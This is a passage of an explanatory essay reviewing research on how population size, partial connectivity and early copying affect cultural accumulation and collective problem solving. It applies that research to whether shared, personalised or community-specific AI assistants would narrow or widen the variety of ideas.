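The best field evidence for an effect of population size comes from farmers and herders. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues counted the tools that 40 such peoples, including the Hopi and the Tuareg, used to get food (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013). On a logarithmic scale, population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of tool parts. Rainfall and temperature, which affect the risk of going hungry, added very little to the explanation.

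However, an earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer peoples by Collard and others had found the reverse, that climate had an effect and population size did not. Collard and colleagues suggest that size may matter only above some threshold, perhaps around 12,000 people, or that hunter-gatherers share information better. A threshold that high would be hard to reconcile with Henrich's account of Tasmania, where the whole population was about 4,000.

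Vaesen, Collard and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside some other cause. Only two supported an effect of population size. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies use the same or very similar data. They also point out, correctly, that a census doesn't show how many people learn from each other. But the effect still appeared among the 40 farming and herding peoples, whose population figures were also census-style estimates.

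Even the positive results have other explanations. Better tools can feed more people, so the tools may have made the population grow. Larger societies also have more full-time smiths and carpenters, whose extra practice could explain their more complicated tools. And in Henrich's model, a "complex" tool is one that is hard to copy, which a tool with many parts may not be. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* notes that researchers in this field use the word in several senses.

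*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a laboratory experiment in which Muthukrishna and colleagues controlled who learned from whom in chains of learners. On tasks such as tying complicated knots, newcomers who could learn from five predecessors did markedly better than those who had only one.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues got a very different result with paper planes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019). Most of their 543 student participants looked at planes built by one, two or four members of the previous "generation", then built their own. After eight generations, planes in the chains with one predecessor flew 1.21 metres further than at the start. Planes in the chains with two or four predecessors did not reliably improve, even though these larger groups had produced better planes to copy in the first generation.

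The results probably differ because of what the learners had to look at. In the knot experiments they could see everyone's scores, and most studied only the best performer. Fay and colleagues made their students examine every plane, including the bad ones. The more planes the students saw, the less their own resembled any of them, and Fay and colleagues suspect that the students couldn't keep so much in mind at once. A large community is useful to learners who can go straight to its best work, but may only confuse others.

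### Specialists

A large community can also divide its knowledge among specialists. Ben-Oren and colleagues modelled populations split into guilds that share no tools. Nobody can remember everything, so in their model each additional tool makes all the others easier to lose. Guilds ease this problem because a potter doesn't need to know what a boatbuilder knows. A simulated population of 1,000 settled at about 2,850 tools without guilds and about 3,540 with ten guilds.

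In a population of 1,000 with ten guilds, each guild has only 100 members. When Ben-Oren and colleagues cut populations with and without guilds to 200 people, the one without guilds kept about 850 tools (30 per cent) and the one with guilds kept about 170 (5 per cent). Even in stable times, populations below about 800 were better off without ten guilds. They suggest that the Norse colony in Greenland, which never had more than several thousand people, may have been too small to support its specialists once contact with other Norse settlements dwindled. Historians have many other explanations for the colony's end.

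Professions with their own assistants would resemble guilds if each assistant knew only its own field. Separate assistants for pharmacists and radiographers might work very well in a hospital at first, but less well if budget cuts left only three people who understood one of the assistants. The model leaves out the new ideas people get by combining tools from different guilds, and any benefit from separate groups trying different things.

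### A community with an assistant

Henrich's model was meant for skills such as making spears and canoes, so applying it to AI assistants is inference, and any values of α and β for a chatbot are guesses. Still, an assistant that stores a community's knowledge and teaches it patiently should reduce copying errors, because learners can repeat a question as often as they need. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that groups of people in experiments are more likely to build on earlier achievements when they can use teaching or language. If an assistant lowered α from 7 to 5 and left β at 1, the break-even size would fall from 616 to 83, and all five sealed communities of 200 would gain skill. The assistant might also spare learners the trouble that Fay's students had by showing them only the best few examples, if somebody knows which those are.

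Storage also helps against random loss. Once a cook has typed in the lemon recipe, it can survive a generation in which nobody learns it. Weavers in Tonga lost a sophisticated technique after European contact, and Henrich and colleagues recount how an old, tattered museum specimen allowed people to begin reconstructing it. Written instructions would have been more useful, though no text can teach everything a weaver learns through practice.

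An assistant could also reduce β. If everyone learns from the same teacher, they may all misunderstand the same things, and fewer of them will stumble on an improvement. Suppose α falls from 7 to 5 but β falls from 1 to 0.5. The break-even size then rises to more than 12,000, so even the community of 1,000 begins to lose skill. This possibility is worth taking seriously because models give a narrow range of answers to open questions. With perfect copying, α and β would both be zero, and the community would neither forget anything nor improve.

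Improvements would then have to come from people who deliberately try something new, and a small community has fewer of them. If people invent at a steady rate, as Ben-Oren and colleagues assume, 200 people have a fifth as many new ideas as 1,000, however good their archive is. They also write less for an assistant to learn from. A new idea may appear in writing only once, which may not be enough for a retrained model to pick it up, as with the strange metaphors that Fortier, Chen and West tested.

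Most tailored assistants are built on a general model trained on text from a vast number of outsiders. A community of 200 with such an assistant is much less isolated than Tasmania was, unless the maker has instructed the assistant to withhold outside ideas. But the general model may not include anything that neighbouring communities have worked out since it was trained.

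## Why partly separated groups can invent more

In Henrich's model, nets improve fastest when everyone can learn from the best netmaker, so the model gives no reason to keep people apart. But it leaves out recombination, in which an invention joins two separate lines of work. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, give the example of the bench vice, which joins a screw to a lever. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, add that medieval shipbuilders hung rudders on a kind of iron hinge that had recently appeared on castle and cathedral doors. Somebody has to develop each part before anyone can combine them, and a population that always copies its current best idea may develop only one.

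### The remedy game

Derex and Boyd asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each student started with six ingredients and had 72 turns. On each turn, the student mixed three ingredients and saw how well the mixture worked. Better remedies earned more money. Two of the 56 possible mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, either A1 or B1. Mixtures containing A1 scored higher and could unlock A2 and then A3, and the B path worked the same way. The next ingredient required both A3 and B3, so neither path led further by itself.

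The students played in groups of six, with 12 groups in each condition. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five students' remedies and scores after every turn. In the partly connected groups, the students worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 turns. From then on, students visited another pair in rotation, each for three turns, and then returned to their original partner.

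The fully connected groups did better at first. When one player found a better ingredient, the others adopted it within two turns in almost 70 per cent of cases. But on average these groups had made their best remedy by turn 35 and gained nothing from the second half of the game. Going back to try the other path would have meant lower scores for a while, and the students were paid by their scores.

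| | Completed path A | Completed path B | Completed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected groups | 50% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Partly connected groups | 91.7% | 66.7% | 58.3% |

All seven partly connected groups that completed both paths then combined them. Chance alone would produce a gap of seven groups to none in only about one in 200 such experiments.

Five partly connected groups failed. In three of them, all the pairs happened to take the same path, so visitors had nothing new to bring. This is what we would expect if each pair chose at random, because three pairs choosing between two paths will all pick the same one a quarter of the time. In the other two groups, the pairs started on different paths, but the pairs that were behind learned of a better remedy through the visits, and the whole group switched to one path before anyone had finished the other.

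Giving the pairs similar advice would make the first kind of failure more common. If each pair had followed the advice of an assistant that recommended path A 80 per cent of the time, all three pairs would have taken the same path in 52 per cent of groups. The 80 per cent figure is about how often the models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study compared time to a river.

Derex and Boyd designed the game so that the best remedies needed both paths. It therefore shows that separation can help when combining ideas is useful, but not how often combining ideas is useful. They think connected groups did better in an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts because its players could jump to any solution at any time. Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. Derex and colleagues cite an analysis of 17.9 million academic papers, in which papers that drew on unusual combinations of earlier work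 were more likely to have a high impact. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, recombination among hunter-gatherers is too rare to observe easily in the field, so researchers have often relied on simulations.

### Many guesses at each fork

A proof about evolutionary algorithms points the same way. These programs search for a solution by making random changes to candidates and keeping the better ones. As *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) recounts, researchers constructed a problem that separate populations of candidates can solve in a reasonable time if they sometimes exchange members. A single merged population, or separate populations that never exchange members, will almost certainly need a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

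In a simplified example, a problem has 20 stages, and each stage offers two equally promising ways to start, one of which is a dead end. A merged population drifts towards one of the two before anyone can see which is better, so its chance of being right at all 20 stages is about one in a million. With ten populations that never share ideas, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about one in 100,000. But if the ten choose separately at each stage and then all copy whichever got furthest, they fail only when all ten choose wrongly at the same stage, so they get through all 20 stages 98 per cent of the time.

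*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) explains that if the populations swap candidates too early, before the dead end is apparent, the wrong choice may take over in all of them. Like the remedy game, this problem was designed to make separation useful, and most real problems are probably less extreme.

### How many groups are best

Players of the remedy game never forgot an ingredient, so small groups had none of the trouble with loss that they have in Henrich's model. Derex and colleagues put loss and recombination into the same model. Its inventions form a branching tree. The first two are A and B. A can lead to AA or AB, B can lead to BA or BB, and the number of possible inventions doubles at each level. A population of 600 simulated people starts with nothing and repeats these steps:

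1. Each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of inventing something one level above the most complex thing they know.
2. Everyone copies what the others in their group know, but imperfectly. On average, a copy loses a fifth of its levels, so complex inventions suffer most.
3. Each person has a 1 per cent chance of spending the next round in another group.

Another rule is that a person must know at least C^r different inventions to improve on one at level C. When r is 1, knowing the steps that led to the invention is enough, but when r is higher, the person also needs to know inventions from other branches. Derex and colleagues tested the population as a single group and split into five, ten and sixty groups.

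| Need for variety | Inventions a person must know to improve on one at level 5 | Best division of 600 people |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 5 | One group |
| Weak (r = 1.3) | 8 | Five groups of 120 |
| Strong (r = 1.6) | 13 | Ten groups of 60 |

The undivided population retains inventions well, but its members all know much the same things and eventually lack the variety to invent more. Sixty groups of ten lose inventions easily. Counting only copying errors, a person has an 11 per cent chance of copying a level-10 invention perfectly. If one member of a group of ten has such an invention, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the other nine copies it perfectly. In a group of 120, that chance is less than one in 700,000. The groups of ten were not very varied either, because they stayed near the bottom of the tree, where there are few different things to invent.

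With ten groups and a strong need for variety, raising the chance of a visit between groups from 1 per cent to 2, 4 and then 10 per cent made the population's inventions less complex, because the groups became alike before they had time to diverge. Less frequent visits always led to more complex inventions in the end, though the population took longer to reach them.

Copying errors were usually harmful, but a low error rate helped the undivided population when the need for variety was weak. Someone who failed to copy ABA and was left with A might then invent AA instead.

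Derex and colleagues kept the total population at 600, so their main results don't show how the best division changes with population size. But how much a group can remember depends on its own size, so a larger population could presumably support more groups. If so, a worldwide church could more safely give each country its own assistant than a small sect could give each congregation one.

### When one large population does better

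Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, also modelled recombination, but in their model an undivided population ends up with more tools than a divided one. People occasionally make a major invention, which brings several related tools with it, and any two major inventions can combine to make another tool. Small populations lose tools more easily. One population of 50 people ended up with about 40,000 tools, while 50 people split into two sealed halves had about 8,000. Migration between the halves gave them more tools, but still fewer than the undivided population.

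The benefit of rare contact was also temporary. A single migrant set off a burst of new combinations, but the receiving population was too small to maintain them and slowly returned to its old level, unless an invention increased the food supply and the population grew enough to remember more. Frequent migration kept the level permanently higher. If this is right, two small communities that hold a joint conference every ten years will have many ideas at the conference and forget most of them before the next.

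The two models differ mainly in whether success with one idea stops people from working on others. Creanza and colleagues assume that it doesn't, so a large population has plenty of variety without being divided. They also assume that every combination of major inventions is useful, which favours whoever has the most inventions to combine. In the remedy game, success with one path did stop people from trying the other. Separation should therefore help most where pursuing an unpromising idea takes a lot of resources, and least where people can tinker with several ideas at once.

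### How fast ideas spread

In *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021) simulated the remedy game on networks of 64, 144 and 324 people. They ran each version 5,000 times and recorded how long someone took to combine the two paths. When inventors told all their contacts at once, fully connected populations took 65 per cent longer than sparse, randomly connected ones. When people passed ideas to one contact at a time, the difference was only 3 per cent.

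No network was best under all conditions. In nested networks, small groups belong to larger ones, as hunter-gatherer camps do. When inventors told all their contacts, these networks were the slowest of the six partly connected designs in seven of the 11 combinations of population size and number of contacts, though they had seemed promising in earlier research. The population of 64 did better with fewer contacts per person, while the population of 324 did better with more, although even 30 contacts is less than a tenth of that population. Luck in the first few inventions mattered more than the design of the network.

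In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024), six copies of GPT-3.5 played a similar game, Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine things such as fire and water to make steam. Pairs that exchanged visits discovered more than a fully connected group, but only when the researchers automatically gave each agent everything its neighbours had found. When the agents had to copy each other's discoveries themselves, they were slow to do so, and the two arrangements did equally well. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and by itself it did no better than random guessing, so today's agents may behave differently.

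Both results suggest that the harm comes from everyone taking up the same idea quickly, and that having many contacts matters mainly because it speeds this up. This is a reason to worry about a shared assistant. If it told everyone about the best known solution as soon as somebody found it, it would resemble the version of Cantor and colleagues' model in which connected populations did badly. Conversation between neighbours is more like the other version. A shared assistant that learns of new ideas only through retraining would spread them with a delay, but one that searches the web could spread them within hours.

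In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 research proposals from groups of AI agents and found that groups with denser communication converged sooner. When they assigned the agents different roles, groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, equivalent to 4.7 distinct ones, while groups of junior researchers with no leader produced the equivalent of 8.1. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9. Telling one assistant to be a theologian and another to be a nurse may therefore add little variety once the two start working together.

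### Four centuries of Go

The board game Go provides a long record of people searching for good ideas. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyses the first two moves of 118,348 games between skilled human players from 1600 to 2024. The games contain 256 different openings, but most are rare. By the formula used for the effective number of models, this variety is equivalent to about 11 equally popular openings.

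In feudal Japan, Go players belonged to a few hereditary schools and almost never met foreigners, and the same openings remained common for centuries. The variety of openings rose sharply in the early twentieth century, when professionals in Tokyo began to experiment, and fell sharply after the Second World War. It recovered in the 1970s and early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as there are now. It then fell to new lows in 1996 and 2012, after the internet had connected players around the world. Over the whole period, variety was greatest at intermediate numbers of players. Since the war, it has been greater when players formed many small communities than when they formed a few large ones.

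This fits the idea that partly separated groups explore more, but much else changed over those four centuries, including the rules. Players may also have abandoned many openings because they were bad. Go programs that learned without any human games have come to choose many of the openings that modern players use, which is some evidence for this. The loss of variety may therefore be partly a healthy case of *transient diversity*, in which different approaches last long enough for people to test them and then give way to agreement.

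Go is also an early example of a whole community taking advice from superhuman AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and serious players now routinely study with such programs. Their openings changed sharply in 2018, but the change soon slowed, and no new families of openings appeared. Variety rose moderately, so shared advice from AI did not make the openings more alike, although they were already close to their least varied when it arrived. Go is a favourable case, however, because a program can rate almost any unusual move reliably, and no assistant can do that for an unusual moral idea.

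### Who benefits from the new ideas

Moser and Smaldino (2023), in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, simulated the remedy game with other networks and found that many small cliques did better than a few large ones. But every network feature that helped the population combine the two paths sooner also made its members' remedies more unequal in quality at that moment. A network of collaborations among 51 people in a university department took an average of 43 steps to combine the paths, while a network of 53 Agta hunter-gatherers took 145. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone is equal, inequality was 0.27 in the department and 0.15 among the Agta.

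This is inequality of knowledge, not income, and in the model it disappears as the new remedy spreads, though that can take a while. In the larger populations that Cantor and colleagues simulated with one-to-one sharing, tightly clustered networks usually found the combination first but took the longest to spread it to a majority of people. In another model, from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the best number of contacts depends on the goal. The group's average payoff was highest with an intermediate number of contacts. With more contacts, people produced fewer different inventions, but the most developed ones reached a higher level.

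### What this means for the three arrangements

These results favour the second arrangement, in which communities have their own assistants and still exchange ideas, for problems that require people to combine separately developed ideas. If people can solve a problem by improving one idea step by step, a single well-connected population, which is closer to the first arrangement, is the better choice. Sealing communities off has little benefit in either case, because they can't combine their ideas with others' and are more likely to lose the ones they have.

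These studies support separate assistants only indirectly, though, because most of them separated real or simulated people and gave none of them an assistant. Different assistants would produce the same benefit only if they led communities to try different things. Communities that share an assistant could also try different things if they worked apart and the assistant did not steer them all in the same direction. The evidence is therefore stronger for partial connectivity than for fragmentation.

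The best amount of contact was also small. In Derex and colleagues' tree model, a person visited another group about once in a hundred rounds, whereas many real communities read and argue with outsiders every day. A tailored assistant might help these communities by delaying outside solutions a little. A congregation that spends two years developing its own way of visiting members with dementia will have something to offer the local hospital. If its assistant had recommended the hospital's method on the first day, the congregation would probably have adopted it and had nothing new to teach the hospital.

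## How copying and advice lead groups to settle too early

Separation helped in the remedy game because players had to develop two paths before anyone could combine them. Many problems have no separate paths to combine, but a group can still do badly on them if its members copy each other too soon. A shared assistant could make this worse by giving everyone the same early answer.

### Landscapes built from choices

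Most simulations of this problem use an *NK landscape*, a method for generating rugged landscapes. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice earns a score that depends on the choice itself and on K of the others, and the solution's payoff is the average score. A computer usually draws the scores at random. When K is 0, people can improve each choice separately, so the landscape has a single hill. As K rises, changing one choice affects the scores of more of the others, so the landscape has more hills where people can get stuck.

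Suppose a congregation has to make three choices about visiting members with dementia: whether to send volunteers by rota or always send the same person, whether to make visits short or long, and whether to hold them at church or at home. N is therefore 3. Let K be 1, so that the score for the visitor also depends on the length, the score for the length on the place, and the score for the place on the visitor. A choice scores 0.6 if it and the choice it depends on both follow the old plan, and 0.9 if both follow the new plan. If the two don't match, the choice being scored gets 0.2 if it follows the new plan and 0.3 if it follows the old one.

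| Plan | Scores (visitor, length, place) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rota, short, at church (old plan) | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Same visitor, short, at church | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Same visitor, long, at church | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.47 |
| Same visitor, long, at home (new plan) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

Changing any one part of the old plan makes it worse, so a congregation that changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.60. A congregation on the third row is one change away from 0.90. But if it hears that its neighbours are getting 0.60 and copies them, it will be better off immediately and will probably never find the best plan.

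In 2007, Lazer and Friedman simulated groups on NK landscapes. Each agent copied its most successful contact or, if no contact was doing better, altered one choice and kept the change if it helped. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) recounts that groups ended up with lower payoffs when everyone could see everyone else's solution than when agents saw only their near neighbours' solutions. Frequent copying had a similar effect. According to *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025), it raised payoffs early on but lowered them in the long run, because it brought the whole group to the same hill before anyone had explored the others.

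### Unlucky early evidence

Groups can also settle too early when nobody copies anybody and people only share their data. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this, and Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with a story about doctors. An old drug works for half of all patients. A new one works for 50.1 per cent, but all the doctors know is that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. They repeat these steps:

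1. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients with whichever drug that doctor currently thinks is better.
2. Each doctor looks at the results, along with those of any contacts.
3. Each doctor uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to update the belief that the new drug is better.

A new drug that is only slightly better than the old one often looks worse. In about 46 per cent of these trials, the new drug will fail more often than it works. If all the doctors see the same unlucky results, they may all go back to the old drug. Nobody then collects more data on the new one, so the mistake is permanent. If each doctor has only a few contacts, some will probably not see those results and will keep testing the new drug. Zollman found that adding links to a network made the group agree sooner but less likely to agree on the better drug.

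Something like this happened with stomach ulcers. Singer and Garzino Demo describe how researchers once had two explanations, excess acid and a bacterial infection. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them almost stopped. A few dissenters persisted, and in the 1980s they produced the evidence that bacteria were the cause. The story illustrates the model well but is weak evidence for it, because people rarely write histories of dissenters who persisted and were wrong.

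Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with different settings and found that having fewer contacts helps only on hard problems. In a group of six, the sparse network beat the fully connected one by only about two percentage points when the better drug worked 51 per cent of the time. The difference disappeared at 53 per cent or above, where fewer than 3 per cent of trials with 1,000 patients would make the better drug look bad. The benefit was greater when researchers ran smaller trials and faded in larger groups. The fully connected network was never more reliable than the sparse one, but it was always faster. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing communication is poor advice, because real researchers seldom know whether their problem is hard in the way that favours sparse networks, and they usually have better remedies, such as collecting more data.

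Many questions that small communities face seem hard in this way. A congregation may have only a dozen members with dementia, and a better way of visiting them might help only a little. It can't run a trial with thousands of patients to detect the difference. If a shared assistant told every congregation that the first two to try a new method had been disappointed, they might all drop it on very little evidence.

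Zollman also found that strong opinions can have the same effect as having few contacts, because researchers who are hard to persuade keep testing an idea that others have abandoned. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, they kept disagreeing and never settled on the truth. This is why scholars now emphasise that diversity should be transient.

### When faster communication helps

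Mason and Watts tested the question on people and got the opposite result to Lazer and Friedman. Their players searched a landscape in groups connected by one of eight different networks, and players did best in the groups where information travelled fastest. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) quotes the study's conclusion that efficient networks "perform unambiguously better".

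Barkoczi and Galesic think the two results conflict because the best network depends on how people choose what to copy. They simulated 100 agents searching landscapes with 15 choices on ten networks, including all eight of Mason and Watts's. In each round, an agent looked at the solutions of a few contacts and considered either the best or the most common one, depending on the rule being tested. It switched only if that solution was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing a single choice in its own solution.

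Slower networks performed better when agents copied their best contact, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but faster networks performed better when agents copied the majority. Mason and Watts's players were especially likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared, so they may have been using something like the majority rule.

On rugged landscapes, the majority rule also gave better final results than copying the best in every network, provided that agents looked at only three contacts. Early in the search, three contacts usually have three different solutions, so there is no majority to follow and the agent explores alone. Later, when a good solution has begun to spread, the majority rule helps it spread further. Looking at nine contacts was worse than looking at three. Copying the best was quicker on a landscape with a single hill.

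An assistant might resemble either kind of copying. If it tells users which method has had the best results, it encourages them to copy the best. If it repeats whatever is most common in its training text, it is closer to the majority rule, but that text contains far more than three people's views, so one method will nearly always be the most common. Users would then lose the early period of exploring alone that made the majority rule work so well.

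The strongest experimental evidence for slower networks comes from Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020). They recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians to build models that predicted, for example, a large company's weekly sales. The sales problem had 14 variables to include or leave out, which gave 16,384 possible solutions. In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem for 15 rounds, starting from the same solutions. People in one group could see the top four solutions from the whole group, while people in the other saw only the solutions of four neighbours.

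After the first round, the average solution was 69 per cent better in the fast groups than in the slow groups. By the end, the slow group had both the better top solution and the better average in all eight trials. If networks made no difference, one kind of group would win all eight in only one of 128 such experiments. Four slow groups and no fast groups found the best possible solution. People in both kinds of group spent the same proportion of their turns exploring, but those in the slow groups started from more varied places and found 36 per cent more distinct solutions.

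However, Brackbill and Centola's software made people behave much like Lazer and Friedman's agents. Participants could add or remove only one variable at a time, and if the score fell, the software restored their previous model. They could copy a complete solution but not discuss it. The experiment confirms that skilled people get stuck under these rules, but it doesn't show that slow networks are better in general. Brackbill and Centola think the rules describe organisations that expect constant improvement or punish risky experiments. That might be true of a hospital but probably not of an artist's studio.

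### Copying a solution and getting help with one

Akçakır and colleagues think the earlier simulations left out the most useful thing people do for each other, which is to help someone who is stuck see a way forward. In 1905, Einstein was stuck on a physics problem and discussed it with a friend, Michele Besso, who reminded him of Ernst Mach's idea that all measurements are relative. This helped Einstein even though Besso had no theory of relativity for him to copy.

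To represent this, Akçakır and colleagues placed 16 agents on a grid of 10,000 squares, each a possible solution. Each agent had one of 100 skills. An agent could see the payoffs of adjacent squares and of any others within six steps that matched its skill. An agent that copied moved to the square of its most successful contact if that square was better than anything it could see. An agent that collaborated learned the payoffs of nearby squares that matched its contacts' skills, then moved to the best square it knew of.

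A group arranged in a line, where each agent knew only its immediate neighbours, did better than a fully connected group when agents only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. On a rugged landscape, the best solution in a group that only copied was worse than the best one found by 16 agents working alone. Copying still raised the average, since everyone eventually reached the leader's level. Groups that only collaborated had outstanding leaders, but many agents were stuck far behind them.

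The fully connected groups got the benefits of both when they collaborated first and copied later. A single round of copying at the end was enough to bring everyone up to the level of the best. This weakens the case for keeping communities apart, because delaying copying preserves variety without requiring anyone to miss useful help. But people have to wait before copying a neighbour's success, which may be difficult when the success is obvious.

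Assistants can support either copying or collaboration. A congregation that asks for the best-known way of visiting people with dementia gets a method to copy. Describing its own scheme and asking what to change is closer to collaboration. In Akçakır and colleagues' model, collaboration works because contacts have different skills, so communities with different assistants would help each other most by frequently giving advice on their separate plans.

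Communities differ in what they want as well as what they know, so one community's success may be of little use to another. In *Network Structure shapes the Impact of Diversity in Collective Learning*, Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2023) simulated 1,000 agents divided into classes that valued the same solutions differently. They describe these as differences in skill, but the mathematics would be the same for differences in taste. On simple problems, diverse populations took longer than uniform ones to find their best solutions. On complex problems, diverse populations did worse than uniform ones when agents had an average of four contacts, and better when agents had an average of 40.

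An agent with many contacts will probably know someone who has a solution that suits it, while an agent with few may not. Because agents value different things, the whole population doesn't rush to adopt the same solution. In this model, then, communities with different values do best with plenty of contact and worst when isolated. The model doesn't include the hostility that contact sometimes produces.

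In all these simulations, agents can see correctly how good a solution is. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) removed that assumption. Its simulated scientists ran experiments and built theories, which were small neural networks, but could judge a theory only against data they had already collected. They consistently overrated their theories, and by more when the world was more complex. Across 2,301 simulations, when scientists more strongly preferred theories that looked successful, the worst quarter of theories tended to be better and the best quarter tended to be worse, with almost no change in the average.

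This matters particularly for moral and social ideas, because early signs of success may be weak evidence of long-term effects. Copying whichever community seems to be flourishing might spare others the worst mistakes but also discourage them from developing anything better.

Several of the arrangements that did well look very different but all delay agreement. Looking at only three contacts does this, and so does having few contacts. In *Better than Best* (Wu, 2023), agents that adopted a randomly chosen better solution could end up ahead of agents that always adopted the best one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) argues that many known ways of improving group decisions, including individual stubbornness and garbled messages, work by prolonging transient diversity.

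However, Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the same methods can do harm by keeping a scientific community from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. If a vaccine works, more people die each month that some community is still exploring alternatives.

### A model of AI advice

O'Brien and colleagues added an AI adviser to Lazer and Friedman's kind of simulation. They used 100 agents and landscapes with N = 20 and K = 5, which have about a million possible solutions. A few agents in the network were very well connected, as in scientific citations. The AI could advise only on the last four of the 20 choices, and agents took its advice only if it improved their payoff.

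They compared four communities:

- In the community with no AI, agents copied their best contact or tried changing one choice.
- In the community with a shared AI, the adviser passed on the last four choices of a top-performing agent, whoever was asking.
- In the community with a personalised AI, the adviser tested all 16 settings of the last four choices in combination with the user's other 16, and recommended the best.
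- In the mixed community, a random half of the agents had the personalised AI and the others had none.

O'Brien and colleagues ran two versions. In one, agents sometimes asked the AI instead of copying a colleague, as when a scientist has AI summarise the literature. In the other, they sometimes asked it instead of exploring, as when a scientist has AI look for patterns in data. The *query rate* is the chance that an agent with access to the AI, when about to copy (in the first version) or explore (in the second), asked the AI instead. Agents copied on a quarter of turns and explored on the rest, so the same query rate means three times as many questions in the second version.

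| What the AI replaced | Query rate | Share of a user's turns spent asking | Best community in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.25 | 6% | Personalised AI |
| Copying | 0.75 | 19% | Mixed |
| Exploring | 0.25 | 19% | Personalised AI, with mixed close behind |
| Exploring | 0.75 | 56% | Mixed |

When the shared AI replaced copying, its users did well in the early rounds but then settled on mediocre solutions, and their solutions became similar faster than those of agents without AI. When the AI replaced exploring, its users did worst of all at every query rate. Four choices that work well for the leader often clash with a user's other 16, so users increasingly rejected the advice.

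Heavy use of the personalised AI could also hurt its users. At the high query rate, when queries replaced exploring, these agents led at first but eventually fell behind the community with no AI. Once the AI had found an agent's best setting for the last four choices, asking again was useless until something else changed, but it still used up a turn in which the agent could have explored. On a more rugged landscape, with K = 10, the advice stayed useful for longer, and asking more often helped.

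The harm from a wasted question is probably exaggerated. Asking a real assistant takes a minute and leaves the rest of the day free, and today's assistants can give advice on all 20 choices. The loss of variety under the shared AI is more likely to occur in practice, because it only requires many people to get advice based on the same few successes.

It is also unclear why the mixed community did so well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the AI's users made quick early gains while the others kept exploring. But a community where half the members ask at a rate of 0.75 also asks half as many questions as one where everyone does. The result might have been just as good if everyone had used the AI at a rate of about 0.38. This matters for policy because the first explanation implies that society needs some people who don't use AI, while the second implies only that everyone should use it less.

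In this model, a "personalised" AI computes its advice from the user's own position on the landscape. The advice doesn't depend on the user's community or values, and all the agents have the same measure of success. A Lutheran assistant that gives every Lutheran the same answer would therefore be a shared AI within the denomination, and its users might all settle on the same hill. A general assistant that asks each congregation about its circumstances before answering would be closer to the personalised AI, even if the whole world used it. So the results support advice that fits the user's situation, which a society can have whether or not each community has its own assistant.

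### Teams of different models

Singer and Garzino Demo favor diversity among the AI systems themselves. They think major discoveries will come from teams of different AI agents, because such teams search more of the landscape, are slower to agree on something misleading, and can divide up tasks that conflict within one mind. Some agents can pursue unlikely ideas, for example, while others check the evidence carefully. Such differences cause friction and misunderstandings in human teams, but Singer and Garzino Demo expect these problems to be much smaller in AI teams.

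They list three ways of making agents differ. The simplest is to increase the randomness in their answers. Another is to give them different instructions, such as to reason as an economist or as a political theorist. The most fundamental is to use models with different training data or designs. They doubt that a single model can achieve the same variety by criticising itself, because the critic would have the same gaps in its knowledge.

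Part of their case rests on a theorem that Hong and Page proved in 2004. For example, suppose a problem has four possible answers, W, X, Y and Z, and Z is the best. Ann can get from W or X to Z but can't improve on Y. Ben can get from Y to Z but can't improve on W or X. Ann is the better problem solver because she succeeds from more starting points. But two people like Ann will fail whenever they start at Y, while Ann and Ben together will always reach Z.

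The general theorem assumes that nobody in a pool of problem solvers can always find the best answer alone, that any lesser answer can be improved by someone in the pool, and that one type of solver is better than all the others. Under these assumptions, if the pool and the groups are large enough, a group picked at random will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals.

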